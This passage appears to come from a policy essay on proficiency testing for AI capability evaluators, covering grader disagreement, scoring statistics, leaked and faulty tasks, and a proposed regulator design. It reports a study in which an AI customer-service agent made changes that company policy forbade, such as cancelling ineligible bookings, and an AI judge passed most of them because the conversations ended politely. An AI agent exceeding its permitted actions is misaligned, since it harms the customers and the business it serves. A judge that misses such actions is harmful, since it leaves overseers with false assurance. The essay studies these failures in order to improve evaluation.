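A result is repeatable if the same evaluator gets it again with the same method. Repeatability is the easiest property to check, but evaluators can't take it for granted. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) reports a test in which a language model graded the same set of medical answers twice, on different days and with the same settings. The verdicts matched in 86.9% of cases.

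Agreement between different graders varies much more. *Vibe Code Bench* (2026), a test of building web applications, compared four models and three people as graders. The people agreed with each other on 89 to 94% of the steps they checked. Three of the models agreed with each other on 86 to 88%, but GPT-5.2 agreed with the other models on only 33 to 39%. An evaluator that used GPT-5.2 as its grader would have reported very different results from evaluators that used any of the others.

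Graders can also agree on which answers are better and still disagree about how good they are. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) had three models rate about 450 transcripts on a scale from 1 to 5. Their ratings were strongly correlated, but Claude Opus 4.5 gave an average of 4.06, Gemini 3 Pro 4.15 and GPT-5.2 3.43. If a regulator required an average of 4, the transcripts would pass with Claude or Gemini as the grader and fail with GPT-5.2.

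A grader can be highly consistent and still be wrong. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) recorded 2,160 conversations in which an AI agent handled airline and retail customers. A language model that judged each transcript twice gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring, which checks what the agent changed in the database, only 56.2% of the time. In 11 conversations, human reviewers confirmed that the agent had made a change the company's policy forbade, such as cancelling a booking that wasn't eligible. The judge passed at least ten of these conversations, apparently because they had ended politely, and a stronger judge passed six.

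### What AI makes harder

#### No true value

Nobody can add a known amount of hacking ability to a model, so X usually has to be calculated from the participants' results. Suppose five evaluators' results average 52, with a spread of 8 points between them. The standard error of that average is 8 / √5, or about 3.6. When the uncertainty of X exceeds 0.3 × s, which is 1.8 here, organisers should use a modified score, z′, that takes this uncertainty into account. The denominator then rises from 6 to √(6² + 3.6²), or about 7. The result of 71 gets a z′ of 2.7, which is a warning instead of a call for action. Reducing the uncertainty to 1.8 would take about 20 evaluators, far more than exist for most risks.

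The average may also underestimate what the model can do. A laboratory measuring lead can easily err in either direction, but evaluators looking for a model's greatest ability mostly err by failing to bring it out. The evaluator who reported 71 may have built the best scaffold. If its logs contain genuine solutions, the other evaluators need to improve their methods, but if the logs show that the model found the answers online, the 71 is wrong. A z-score of 3.2 can't distinguish these cases, so a high result should lead to an investigation of every evaluator's methods.

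#### Models that change or disappear

A company can update a model without changing its name, or retire it before evaluators find out why they disagree. Open models are easier to keep fixed because each evaluator can save a copy, which is probably one reason the Network used them so often. But the best open models are some months behind the most capable closed ones. Evaluators who agree on an open model may still disagree on a stronger model that makes better use of a large budget.

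Even a saved copy of a model can behave differently on different systems. The pilot's list of possible causes of disagreement includes hardware, cloud hosting and quantisation, which compresses a model so that it needs less memory.

#### Leaked tasks

Anyone who has seen a test question can copy it, whereas a water sample is used up when a chemist tests it. Every additional evaluator increases the chance that tasks end up in training data or that one participant tells another what to expect. An organiser therefore needs new tasks for almost every round, and good agent tasks are expensive to build.

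#### Shared mistakes

Evaluators who use the same faulty test can agree on a wrong result. In the agent exercise, the instructions for one InterCode task called a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another task, both models failed all ten times, apparently because the test system couldn't download a file that opened normally in a web browser. Any institute using the same set-up would probably have reported the same failures. Keyword searches found signs of such faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's.

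A common method spreads such mistakes to every evaluator that uses it. If all evaluators had used the judge that Im tested, they would all have missed the forbidden changes, and their z-scores would still have been close to zero.

### A design for a regulator

A regulator such as the AI Office could run a proficiency test that accounts for these problems. The design below is a proposal, and no regulator is known to run such a test yet.

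The regulator would choose an open model and publish a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It would host one copy for all participants so that differences in hardware and compression don't affect the results. For a closed model, the developer would have to agree to keep one version available until the last correction was finished.

The regulator would commission new tasks and have people solve each one first, which should catch errors such as a wrong file name. It would divide the tasks at random into two sets, use one for the exercise and keep the other for checking corrections. Evaluators would run the tasks on the regulator's computers, without internet access, and couldn't take copies away.

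**The rounds.** Each evaluator would first use its own method, then a common scaffold and budget. In a final round, all evaluators would grade the same finished transcripts. Evaluators A and B might get these invented results:

| Round | What evaluators share | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own method | Model and tasks | 44 | 57 | 13 |
| Common set-up | Model, tasks, scaffold and budget | 53 | 57 | 4 |
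| Grading only | The same finished transcripts | 53 | 57 | 4 |

Ignoring chance, A's scaffold and budget explain 9 points of the gap. The other 4 remain when both evaluators grade identical transcripts, so they come from scoring. The grading round is also the only one in which the regulator can come close to knowing the true value, because it can check whether the agent obtained the hidden flag or changed the database, and ask experts to settle unclear cases.

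The regulator would announce s before the comparison and ask for enough repeated runs to keep chance error well below it. If a single run has a standard error of 4 points, averaging five independent runs reduces it to about 1.8, which would be acceptable if s is 6 but rather large if s is 3. Evaluators would submit sealed results by a deadline, with logs of every prompt, action, answer, grade and crash.

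The regulator would review the logs of any evaluator with a z-score above 2 or below -2. It would also read a sample of logs from evaluators near the average, since they may share a mistake. After fixing a fault, an evaluator would run the reserved tasks. The regulator would publish both the original and the corrected result, as the Network did for Singapore.

Adan and colleagues recommend that participants in joint tests get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. Direct access would be essential for testing whether evaluators agree, because an evaluator that doesn't run the model has no results of its own to compare.

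If the regulator penalised evaluators for a z-score of 3, it would reward agreement, as a bonus for accuracy would, and give evaluators with unusually good scaffolds a reason not to use them fully. It would be better to penalise an evaluator for failing to explain or correct a discrepancy than for the discrepancy itself. The AI Office could later include an evaluator's record of explanations and corrections in its scoring system, and accreditors could use the record too.

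Evaluators might also work harder on a proficiency test than on an ordinary evaluation. To check, the regulator could ask for the logs of a recent ordinary evaluation and compare its token budget and the number of prompts the evaluator tried with those in the proficiency test.

The exercise would also take up scarce staff time. In the earlier example, the ten organisations could together do five more evaluations a year than developers needed. If a yearly proficiency test took each organisation as long as a full evaluation, it would use the equivalent of ten evaluations, twice the spare capacity. A test that took a quarter of the time would use the equivalent of 2.5, which would fit. The regulator could keep the test short by covering one kind of risk at a time and running the common set-up and grading rounds only when the first results differed by more than the accepted spread.
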